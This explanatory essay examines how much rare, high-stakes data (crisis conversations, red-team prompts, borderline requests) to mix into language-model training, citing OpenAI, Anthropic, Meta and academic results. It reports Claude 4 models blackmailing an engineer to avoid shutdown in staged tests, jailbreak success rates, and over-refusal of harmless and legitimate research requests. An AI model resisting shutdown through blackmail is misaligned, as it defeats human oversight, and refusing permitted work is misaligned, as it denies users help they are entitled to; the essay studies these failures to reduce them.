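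Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a great many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Bentley and colleagues (*JMIR AI*, 2026) put at roughly 1.2 million people. At the mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.05% of messages is nine million. OpenAI therefore has plenty of real cases, but a random sample small enough for people to read would contain few of them.

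A company with access to the logs can search them instead. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the messages that show signs of suicide risk and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. From two million messages it returns 900 real cases and about 2,000 false alarms, so clinicians have to read 2,900 messages instead of two million. OpenAI accepts such false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases. But the 100 messages the classifier misses are probably the vaguest, and those may be the most useful for training.

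The fifty messages in the random sample would also have to cover explicit plans and faint hints, teenagers and pensioners, and dozens of languages. A sample of single messages, however large, would miss some cases entirely. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own and become alarming only when read with something the user wrote earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation.

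There is a further reason to oversample that has nothing to do with stakes, which is that extra examples of a common request soon stop teaching the model much. Suppose the error on each kind of prompt is proportional to $1/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of training examples of that kind, and that examples of one kind don't help with another. With frequencies $f_i$, stakes $c_i$ and room for $N$ examples, the developer wants to minimise

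$$\sum_i \frac{f_i\,c_i}{n_i} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

One more example of kind $i$ lowers the total by about $f_i c_i/n_i^2$. At the best split, this reduction is the same for every kind, since otherwise the developer could lower the total further by swapping examples of one kind for another. So $n_i$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{f_i c_i}$.

Even if a bad crisis reply is no worse than a bad recipe, this rule gives crisis messages 2.2% of the data, or about 2,200 examples in 100,000, compared with 50 in a random sample. If a bad crisis reply is 1,000 times as bad, the share is 41%. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that training on recipes does not improve crisis replies. If ordinary training does improve them, the developer needs far fewer crisis examples, and perhaps none.

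### How OpenAI trained on these conversations

OpenAI began by writing detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. It then measured how the existing model did, checked the taxonomies with outside experts, trained the model further, and measured again. More than 170 clinicians took part. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, and others rated replies from different models. OpenAI also changed the product, for example by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. It didn't say what share of the training data sensitive conversations made up, so the results are evidence for working deliberately on rare cases but don't show what proportion to use.

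The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October update, except in the last row, where clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o. The second row follows from the first.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies on hard tests | 77% to 91% | 27% to 92% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in poor replies on hard tests | 61% | 89% | 94% |
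| Estimated fall in poor replies in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies according to clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

The rise from 77% to 91% was measured on more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI picked because they were likely to go wrong. Developers need a test like this because the model would pass on nearly every typical conversation, so an improvement wouldn't show. The 65% is the drop in how often ChatGPT replies poorly in actual use, but OpenAI published no starting rate. If 10% of replies to suicidal users were poor, a 65% fall leaves 3.5%, and if 1% were poor, it leaves 0.35%. At nine million messages a week, those remaining rates would mean 315,000 and 31,500 poor replies a week.

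For self-harm, the two measures show similar falls, but for psychosis and mania the fall was 89% on the hard test and 65% in traffic. A developer who had only the hard test would have overestimated the improvement for users.

Both measures have weaknesses. OpenAI built the hard tests around cases that its existing models answered badly. A new model would probably do better on those cases even if it were no better overall, because it would fail on different ones. The traffic figure for self-harm also covers a period in which OpenAI added other safeguards, so training can't account for all of the improvement. The clinicians' ratings are independent of both measures, but pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies. Still, every measure improved in all three areas, which is hard to explain unless the model really did get better.

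The harm to ordinary use was small. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%. Nobody has shown that the crisis training caused the drop.

In the 2026 follow-up, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry serious concerns from one conversation to the next. On difficult tests with long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is consistent with the toy case with separate settings, because the notes are used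 only when the system has recognised a serious risk.

There is some evidence that gains on other tasks don't automatically carry over to rare, high-stakes situations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations with users at risk of self-harm, 97.7% of GPT-5.4's replies were acceptable, compared with 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Over the same releases, scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, rose from 48.1 to 60.5. The simulated users are adversarial, and GPT-5.4's score comes from its latest version, which may include later fixes. But a model can evidently get much better at medicine while getting worse with users at risk of self-harm.

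Results from other companies' models are similar. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published tests of 77 model variants on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. It used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, but they still helped with stories that seemed to be about the user's own death, and occasionally with farewell notes to relatives. Years of attention to obvious emergencies had only partly improved how models handled requests that look like writing tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations in this field had concentrated on emergencies.

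### From chat training to agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on carry-over. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in tests designed to tempt them. In one test, a model reading a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the misbehaviour to a gap in the training data. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its data on good conduct was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for a model acting on its own. The team also considered whether another part of the training had rewarded misconduct, but rejected this because further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour. *Questionnaire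 Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with the same pattern, in which standard preference training fixed a misaligned model's chat answers but not its conduct in agentic tasks.

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like the test. The team generated tens of thousands of them and first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. They then had the model write better responses to the same sort of scenario by giving it instructions about ethics and honesty, which they removed before training. The new responses avoided the bad action and also explained what was wrong with it.

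Finally, they tried quite different scenarios, in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In the published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their decisions.

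| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour in staged temptations |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, bad action avoided | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, better-reasoned responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

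Training on the advice matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the data. Its effects also carried over further, as the resulting model did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore hide a fault that still appears in other situations.

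Independent researchers have found much the same. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write and answer about 14,000 single-turn ethical dilemmas, then trained it on its best answers. The dilemmas came in matched pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had given permission. In the email scenarios, misbehaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, with almost no over-refusal. Training on a similar number of more simply generated prompts, answered with the same written principles in view, lowered it to 11.6%. Training on a curated safety dataset lowered it only to 27.2%, though that dataset had just 1,900 examples. The improvement carried over unevenly. On a test of harmful requests to agents, the harm score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8.

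### Why common cases leave so much open

A model that aims at the user's welfare and one that aims at the user's approval would write the same lasagna recipe. They would respond differently only when the user wants to hear something harmful. If nearly all of the training data consists of recipes, it gives the developer almost no information about which model they are getting.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this problem in a controlled setting. Their models assigned ships to trade routes, either by following the rules of a fictional charter or by picking the most profitable option. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the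 time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the two conflicted and the profitable option was chosen. With this change, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, although its ordinary chat responses still favored the charter.

This is good evidence that a few decisive cases can outweigh a great many ordinary ones. It supports including such cases, but it also suggests that they may need to be only a few per cent of the mix. Mistakes in them also matter more. A careless labeler who gets 164 of the decisive cases wrong could change how the model behaves in all such cases, whereas 164 wrong recipes would have little effect.

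The same study found limits to what a model learns from descriptions. When the fine-tuning data demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed those five almost perfectly. It followed the other two, which appeared only in documents, 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. The figures for a smaller Gemma model were 37% and 26%. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with documents, using stories and texts about Claude's intended character to reduce blackmail from 65% to 19%. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match what the large companies do. Even so, a developer who cares about a particular situation would be unwise to rely on descriptions alone.

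### Which cases, and how well answered

The Anthropic results support the claim that ordinary training doesn't reliably carry over, but they suggest that simply calling for more rare cases is misguided. Nearly tripling the number of test-like scenarios cut misbehaviour from about 3% to 1%. Improving the responses while keeping the number of scenarios roughly the same cut it from 15% to 3%. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data as a last step, to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. When the team skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as with no advice data.

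The team's preference model, which scored responses for reinforcement learning, was even worse at picking good transcripts than a simple filter for the bad action. The researchers think it was poorly calibrated on such situations. If Anthropic had just sampled these prompts more often and trained on that model's scores, it would have reinforced unreliable judgments.

For a developer worried about crisis messages, this suggests paying experienced counsellors to write a few hundred excellent replies before collecting thousands of mediocre ones. It also suggests collecting data on related situations. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's own conduct, so conversations about how to help a distressed friend might improve replies to people who are distressed themselves, though nobody seems to have tested this.

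Varying the training scenarios also helps. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their existing chat prompts about harmful requests. The model had no reason to use the tools, and the requests stayed the same, but during training its behaviour improved faster in tests that tempted it to misbehave. A developer could therefore make training scenarios considerably more varied without changing the share of the data that concerns harm.

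None of these experiments varied the share of high-stakes cases in a full training mix while holding the number and quality of those cases fixed, so they give no reason to prefer a 10% share over a 2% share. Most of them also tested how mid-sized models, acting as agents, handled staged temptations.

### Guessed and extreme stakes

Severity figures are guesses, as critics of oversampling point out. The estimate of lost lifetime above relies on several, and changing any of them changes the result. But a developer only needs enough accuracy to make a decision. If training on a few thousand well-answered conversations nearly removes a serious fault, they are worth buying whether a bad crisis reply is 200 or 20,000 times as bad as a bad recipe. The guess matters much more when improving crisis replies makes ordinary replies worse, as it may when the model can't tell crisis messages from ordinary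 ones. The critics' objection holds for those messages, and the developer has to justify its severity figure.

Very large stakes cause a different problem, because the data mix can depend almost entirely on a severity estimate that nobody can check. Suppose one request in 100 million comes from someone planning a mass killing, and a bad reply is a billion times as bad as a bad recipe. Frequency times stakes is then 10 for these requests, against about 1 for everything else, so they get 91% of the weight. Lowering the severity estimate by a factor of 1,000 reduces their share to 1%.

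The best reply is that a situation's weight in the target needn't equal its share of the training data. The square-root rule only reduces 91% to 76% because it assumes that every extra example keeps helping. In practice, a developer can stop adding cases once the model no longer improves on similar cases held back for testing, however high the stakes. Other defences can then address the remaining risk, such as the classifiers OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6, which check answers as the model writes them and can halt unsafe ones. Limiting the training data this way works well when the developer can test the behaviour. If nobody knows how to simulate a catastrophe, the developer can't tell when to stop adding cases, and much of the objection still stands.

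### Invented cases

Developers can find real crisis messages in their logs, but many of the situations that worry them most have hardly ever happened, so someone has to invent examples. Kutasov and colleagues report that the users Claude invented introduced themselves by name, gave far too much background, and wrote in neat paragraphs. Such giveaways increase the risk that a model learns to be careful only with invented messages.

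One reply is that the realism of the prompts may matter less than it seems. When the Anthropic team skipped the step that made the advice prompts more natural, misbehaviour rose only from 1% to 2%, within the margin of error. But the test scenarios were invented too, so this shows that training on one kind of fiction carries over to another. OpenAI's estimates from real traffic are better evidence that deliberate training helps real people, but OpenAI had real conversations to learn from.

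A developer can narrow the gap between constructed examples and real use by altering real messages one detail at a time and by checking the finished model on real traffic. Neither is possible for an agent's first chance to sabotage its overseers. The realistic alternative to constructed examples is then no examples at all, and Claude 4 is a fair indication of what happens without them.

### Examples too hard for the model

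Rare moral cases are often difficult, and difficult examples can make a model worse. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (ICML 2025), Gao, Li and colleagues measured the difficulty of preference pairs by training models on half of a dataset and checking how badly those models predicted the preferred response in the other half. The researchers then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO. Including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate on a general chat benchmark by 9.4%.

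The researchers argue that these pairs exceeded the models' capacity. Among three Qwen models, the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the largest, with 14 billion, did best when trained on the easiest 81%. To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, the researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, which didn't help. But reversing all of those labels would help only if most of them were wrong, so a large minority of wrong labels could still have caused the harm.

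This should be less of a problem for larger models, and the models behind the main chatbots have far more than 14 billion parameters. The benchmark also contained general requests, so an improvement in crisis replies would barely change the score. A high-stakes pair of replies also isn't always hard to judge, since a reply that urges a suicidal person to get help is easy to tell from one that explains a method.

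Other researchers disagree about whether hard examples are harmful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also found that they lower results under plain DPO, but argues that they are informative if the training method handles them properly. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs that are hardest for a trained model to separate, the opposite of Gao and colleagues' filter. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that the most useful examples were those the model usually fails but sometimes solves. The effect of hard examples probably depends on the training method.

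The objection is strongest for ambiguous crisis messages. If clinicians disagree about a quarter of replies, many comparisons of those replies will be hard to predict and some will be wrong. Training on them with plain DPO could do harm, but filtering out hard pairs would remove the cases the developer set out to add. The developer can use demonstrations instead. Several clinicians can agree on one good reply to a difficult message, and the developer can train on it directly, so the model doesn't have to learn a fine distinction between two doubtful replies.

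## How much red-team data to mix in

Researchers have measured the effects of oversampling most thoroughly with red-team data, which pairs red-teamers' prompts with the responses the developer wants. Public collections of these prompts are easy to find, and another model can judge within seconds whether a response was harmful, so a small team can train a model on each of several mixes and compare the results. This is much harder with crisis messages because real ones are private.

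### Three kinds of request and two kinds of error

A model can err by complying with a harmful request, such as one for a convincing scam email, or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. It could avoid the first error by refusing everything and the second by answering everything, so a useful test of a data mix has to count both.

The mix has up to three kinds of requests. Harmful requests come with a refusal or a safe alternative, and ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, come with full answers. Borderline requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, also come with helpful answers. Meta's 2023 tests of its Llama 2 model included a borderline request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet. The model responded as if the request were about crack cocaine and suggested treatment for addiction.

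Borderline requests matter because, without them, a model may learn to refuse because of a single word. Suppose 1,000 of the harmful requests contain the word "kill", and so do 50 of the ordinary ones, mostly about stopping a computer program. A model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" is right on 95% of these requests. If the developer adds 1,000 harmless requests that contain the word, the same rule is right only 49% of the time, and the model has to learn from the rest of the sentence. In the toy case, borderline examples help the model learn two caution settings instead of one.

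### Meta's experiments with Llama

Meta's Llama 2 team called safety "inherently a long-tail problem", because the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. The team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety examples made up between 0% and about 10% of the data.

As the share rose, the average safety score improved greatly and the worst responses disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed the same. The team thought helpfulness held steady because the model already had so much data for it. The 1% version had about 1,000 safety examples, or 0.1% of its data, and safety kept improving well beyond that point. If dangerous requests make up one message in 2,000, a mix in natural proportions would have missed most of this gain. However, the scores came from Meta's own reward models,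 and a model trained to score well on a reward model will tend to do so.

Average helpfulness also did not reflect an increase in false refusals. The rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts (from one refusal to eight) and from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts. With 10% of the safety data, the model wrote jokes for a comedy roast and added a reminder to be kind. With 25%, its response began with a refusal. With all of the safety data, a model playing a woman with strong opinions about pizza declined an invitation to go for a slice, on the grounds that such opinions were unsuitable for a professional setting.

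In 2024, Meta added borderline prompts to Llama 3's training data as well as its tests. It found that the model with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than the one with 70 billion to reach similar safety. The larger model was better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, so it also struck a better balance between wrongly answering harmful requests and wrongly refusing borderline ones. Meta used a different safety mix for each model size. It also found that safety training in English didn't readily carry over to other languages, and that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity.

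### More ordinary data beside the same refusals

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get round a model's refusals), each paired with a safe response. They added between 4,000 and 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a public set of general instructions, so the safety share fell from a half to a sixth. Adding more OpenOrca data preserved more general ability but made the safety gains smaller in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

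This is close to the test proposed earlier for whether the share or the number of safety examples matters. If each run went through the safety examples the same number of times, their share mattered.

How the developer trains can matter more than the share, however. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

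| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Conversation score out of 10 | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 7.65 | 71.2% |
| 4,000 safety examples, all weights | 0.05% | 6.64 | 60.4% |
| The same plus 12,000 ordinary examples, all weights | 16.3% | 6.80 | 61.4% |
| 4,000 safety examples, LoRA | 7.8% | 7.64 | 70.2% |

Adding the 12,000 ordinary examples reduced safety a good deal and restored little ability. The LoRA version trained only on safety data and still beat the mixed version on all three measures. The contrast was starker with Llama 3.1-8B. Training all its weights on safety data alone cut its score on a general knowledge test from 54% to 9%, and Mou and colleagues saw that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. With LoRA the score stayed at 53%. But these tests contain no borderline requests, so a LoRA-trained model could be good at mathematics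 and still refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) accidentally ran into the same problem while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They expanded their harmful prompts from 50 to 465, producing 1,539 refusal examples, but kept only 200 examples of general data. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. When they raised that share back to 48.7%, over-refusal fell to 23.5%.

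They then kept the refusals and the 280 examples of helpful answers fixed and varied only the general data:

| General data in the mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Menezes and colleagues found the best balance between 40% and 50%, and they recommend 40%. The drop from 11 wrongly refused requests to two or three is probably real, but the counts from 40% upwards differ by only one or two requests, too few to show which share in that range is best. They acknowledge this, and add that they trained only one model, once at each share. They later tested their final model, whose mix was 48.3% general data, on larger sets. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

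### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Many companies take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for a narrow task such as translation. This can weaken the refusals, so a common precaution is to mix in some safety data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested the precaution on seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with a selection method of their own. The figures are the average share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer:

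| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Every row except the first has the same ratio. Roughly 70 to 100 random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's rate of unsafe answers, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails for the increase.

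Their selection method uses the model's internal activity to measure how much more strongly the reference response refuses than the model's own response. It favours requests that the model currently gets wrong. It also considers only examples in which the response refuses a harmful request, and this filter accounts for part of the gain. A rival method that also keeps only refusals, then balances them across types of harm, reduced Llama's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%, which is still worse than adding no safety data.

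The team also varied the ratio while fine-tuning on school mathematics. Adding more randomly chosen BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A little Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes reduced safety again. The researchers suggest that a narrow set of examples may teach a model to recognise a few patterns of risk instead of the general boundary between safe and unsafe. Where safety improved, over-refusal usually rose.

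A separate experiment supports choosing requests that the model fails on. Zhang and colleagues split harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired them all with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the answered prompts made all three models safer than training on the refused ones. *GR-SAP* (2026), which describes another way to preserve safety during fine-tuning, applies the same idea. The model answers fewer than 10% of that method's harmful prompts unsafely, and the method raises the share of those prompts to half. This oversampling within the safety data depends on the model's mistakes, not on how common or serious a request is.

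### Why no ratio carries over

Published ratios vary widely. *GR-SAP* found that a 10% share of safety data was enough to keep a model's refusals intact. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues got safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals made up about 5% of the mix. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) settled on 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 borderline ones.

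| | Safety examples in that stage of training | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1% | full alignment |
| Llama 2 | up to 10% | pretraining |
| *GR-SAP* | 10% | full alignment |
| Mou and colleagues | 17% to 50%, or 100% with LoRA | full alignment |
| Li and colleagues | 50%, the rest borderline | 52,000 general instructions |
| Menezes and colleagues | about 51% when general data is 40% | 291,000 general instructions |

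Much of the spread comes from what each team counts as the mix. Li and colleagues first trained on ordinary instructions in a separate stage. If both stages count, their harmful requests make up about 2% of the data, not 50%. Counted the same way, the refusals in Menezes and colleagues' data make up about 0.5%. Neither way of counting makes the figures comparable, because a model probably responds more strongly to safety examples when it trains on them last than when they are scattered through the rest of the data.

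The remaining differences are real, because a small model needs a larger share of safety data than a big one, and a model that already refuses most harmful requests needs only the cases it gets wrong. Mou and colleagues found that their models gained more safety but lost more general ability when the ordinary data came from LIMA, a small collection of carefully written answers, instead of OpenOrca. The Llama 2 team noticed that models whose pretraining data had been filtered less aggressively needed fewer safety examples, perhaps because they had already been trained on more text about harmful subjects.

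A developer can still learn from these studies which quantities to vary, but has to find the ratio by trying several on their own model.

### Counting refusals

To compare mixes, the developer also needs a reliable count of over-refusals, but the usual tests give conflicting results. Li and colleagues compared their 2,400 examples with WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000. On XSTest, a set of handwritten harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the Llama model trained on the small set refused 34.8% and the one trained on WildJailbreak refused 6.4%. On FalseReject, a harder set, the figures were 10.5% and 48.7%, so the choice of test would have determined which dataset looked better.

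The definition of a refusal matters nearly as much. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology research questions to a panel of leading models and found that they refused 30.2% of the time. Counting partial and missing answers as refusals raises the figure to 47.3%. Many tests look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they miss refusals that are worded differently. Menezes and colleagues read the six responses that their test had scored as failures to refuse a harmful request and found that four were refusals.

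Refusals can also fall mostly on one group of users, such as biologists. Three of the models in *RefusalBench* refused more than half of the prompts written as plainly legitimate research. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of these and only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so it can't have been responding mainly to risk. Because biologists send few of a chatbot's messages, a developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate could easily miss these refusals.

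Some refusals aren't caused by the training mix. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with safeguards that send some requests to an older model. The testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Adding borderline biology questions to the training data wouldn't help users when the safeguards keep their questions from reaching Fable 5.

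Another difficulty is that small tests are much better at detecting the benefit of extra safety data than the over-refusal it can cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful compliance from 10% to 5%, a developer needs about 430 harmful prompts for each version of the model. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 1% to 1.5% with the same probability takes about 7,700 harmless prompts per version. Testing both versions on the same prompts lowers these numbers somewhat.

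### The break-even point

Raising over-refusal by half a percentage point affects far more messages than the safety gain does, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 500 of every million messages are dangerous requests and the model answers 10% of them badly. If extra red-team data halves that rate, it avoids 25 bad answers. If it also raises over-refusal from 1% to 1.5%, the model refuses about 5,000 more harmless requests. The extra data is then worthwhile only if one bad answer is worse than about 200 refusals.

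In general, let $q$ be the share of dangerous requests, $\Delta f$ the fall in the failure rate on them, and $\Delta r$ the rise in over-refusal. The extra data pays if one bad answer is worse than

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta r}{q\,\Delta f}$$

refusals. With the figures above, this is $0.9995 \times 0.005$ divided by $0.0005 \times 0.05$.

Most bad answers don't lead to harm, because the user is curious or incompetent, or could have found the same information elsewhere. If one bad answer in 1,000 leads to serious harm, and preventing each bad answer takes 200 refusals, the developer is accepting 200,000 refusals to prevent one such case. If each refusal wastes two minutes, that is about 280 days of wasted time, compared with less than seven hours to prevent a single bad answer. Accepting 280 wasted days is clearly worth it to prevent a death, but clearly not to prevent a rude poem. So the safety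 share should probably differ by type of harm instead of being a single ratio for all red-team data.

Some refusals also do more harm than others. In one prompt from Llama 2's safety tests, the user claims to run an emergency room and asks how suicidal patients might outsmart the staff. If the claim is true, a refusal could put patients at risk.

The figure of 200 also depends on over-refusal rising equally across all harmless messages. In practice it is concentrated in borderline ones, so test results need careful interpretation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, states that its model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Hardly anyone would use a model that refused 18.5% of their harmless requests, so the test's harmless requests must be much closer to the boundary than ordinary traffic is.

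Llama 2's results allow a rough correction, because Meta measured ordinary and borderline prompts separately. The next table combines its rises in false refusals, from 0.006% to 0.05% and from 15% to 27%, with the same 25 bad answers avoided:

| Borderline requests per million | Extra refusals | Refusals per bad answer avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 560 | 22 |
| 10,000 | about 1,640 | 65 |
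| 50,000 | about 6,420 | 257 |

The break-even point depends heavily on how often users send harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer can estimate that frequency from the logs, so the advocates of matching real use have a good point here. Even someone who wants to oversample harmful requests needs the natural frequencies to judge the downsides of doing so.

### What borderline examples change

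So far the developer has only been able to buy safety with refusals. Borderline examples offer a better exchange. Li and colleagues started from a Llama model with no safety training and tried different amounts of each kind of data:

| Harmful requests | Borderline requests | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,800 | 0 | 0.70% | 12.2% |
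| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.05% | 1.6% |

Adding more than about 1,000 harmful requests made little further difference to either error. Adding 1,200 borderline requests removed nearly nine-tenths of the over-refusals and raised the unsafe rate by a quarter of a percentage point. If a million messages again include 500 dangerous requests, and also 10,000 borderline ones, the borderline examples prevent about 1,060 refusals and lead to 1.25 more bad answers. A developer would leave these examples out only if they thought one bad answer was worse than about 850 refusals.

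That is a very favourable result, partly because the test used borderline prompts from the same process that had generated the training prompts. On five outside benchmarks, the finished model refused between 10.5% and 51.9% of harmless requests. Li and colleagues also compared three training sets of equal size on outside tests, which give these averages:

| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
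|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half harmful, half borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| All borderline | 27.4% | 18.1% |

With the same assumptions about traffic, going from all harmful to half and half prevents about 2,875 refusals and allows about 11 more bad answers, or one for every 250 refusals prevented. The half-and-half set has a better combined score (F1), 82 against 60. But F1 weights the percentages for safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones equally, regardless of how often each kind of prompt occurs or how much each error matters. Someone who considers a bad answer worse than 250 refusals should prefer the all-harmful set despite its lower score. The tradeoff is also worse here than in the previous table because the borderline examples replaced harmful ones instead of being added to them, so a developer with room for both should add borderline examples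 and keep the harmful ones.

A one-to-one ratio isn't a general rule for borderline data either. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) used about two harmful prompts for every five sensitive ones. Menezes and colleagues improved their model while leaving the share of general examples almost unchanged. The model had been refusing people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so they nearly doubled the helpful examples and repeated the best ones about crises. Over-refusal fell from 8 of 34 requests to 4. Examples aimed at a known mistake seem to help more than general ones.

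Good borderline examples take some effort to write. Li and colleagues have one model rewrite a harmless prompt to sound more alarming until a safety model flags it, and another check that it is still harmless. The first model's instructions include the example of a parent asking how to track a son's social media accounts, which could mean following them or breaking into them. A professional reviewer accepted 91% of a sample of 200 finished prompts. If that rate holds for all 1,200, about 100 are either plainly harmless, and so wasted, or really harmful. The harmful ones are worse because training then rewards the model for answering them.

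The wording of refusals also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety data whose responses refuse and give reasons with data whose responses give only the reasons. Models trained on reasons alone answered more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A model can learn a stock opening such as "I can't help with that" without learning what makes a request harmful, because the opening is the same for every harmful request. A developer could therefore reduce over-refusal by rewriting the responses, without changing the mix of prompts.

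Results from current models suggest that reducing one error needn't increase the other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models. This fits Meta's finding that larger models are better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

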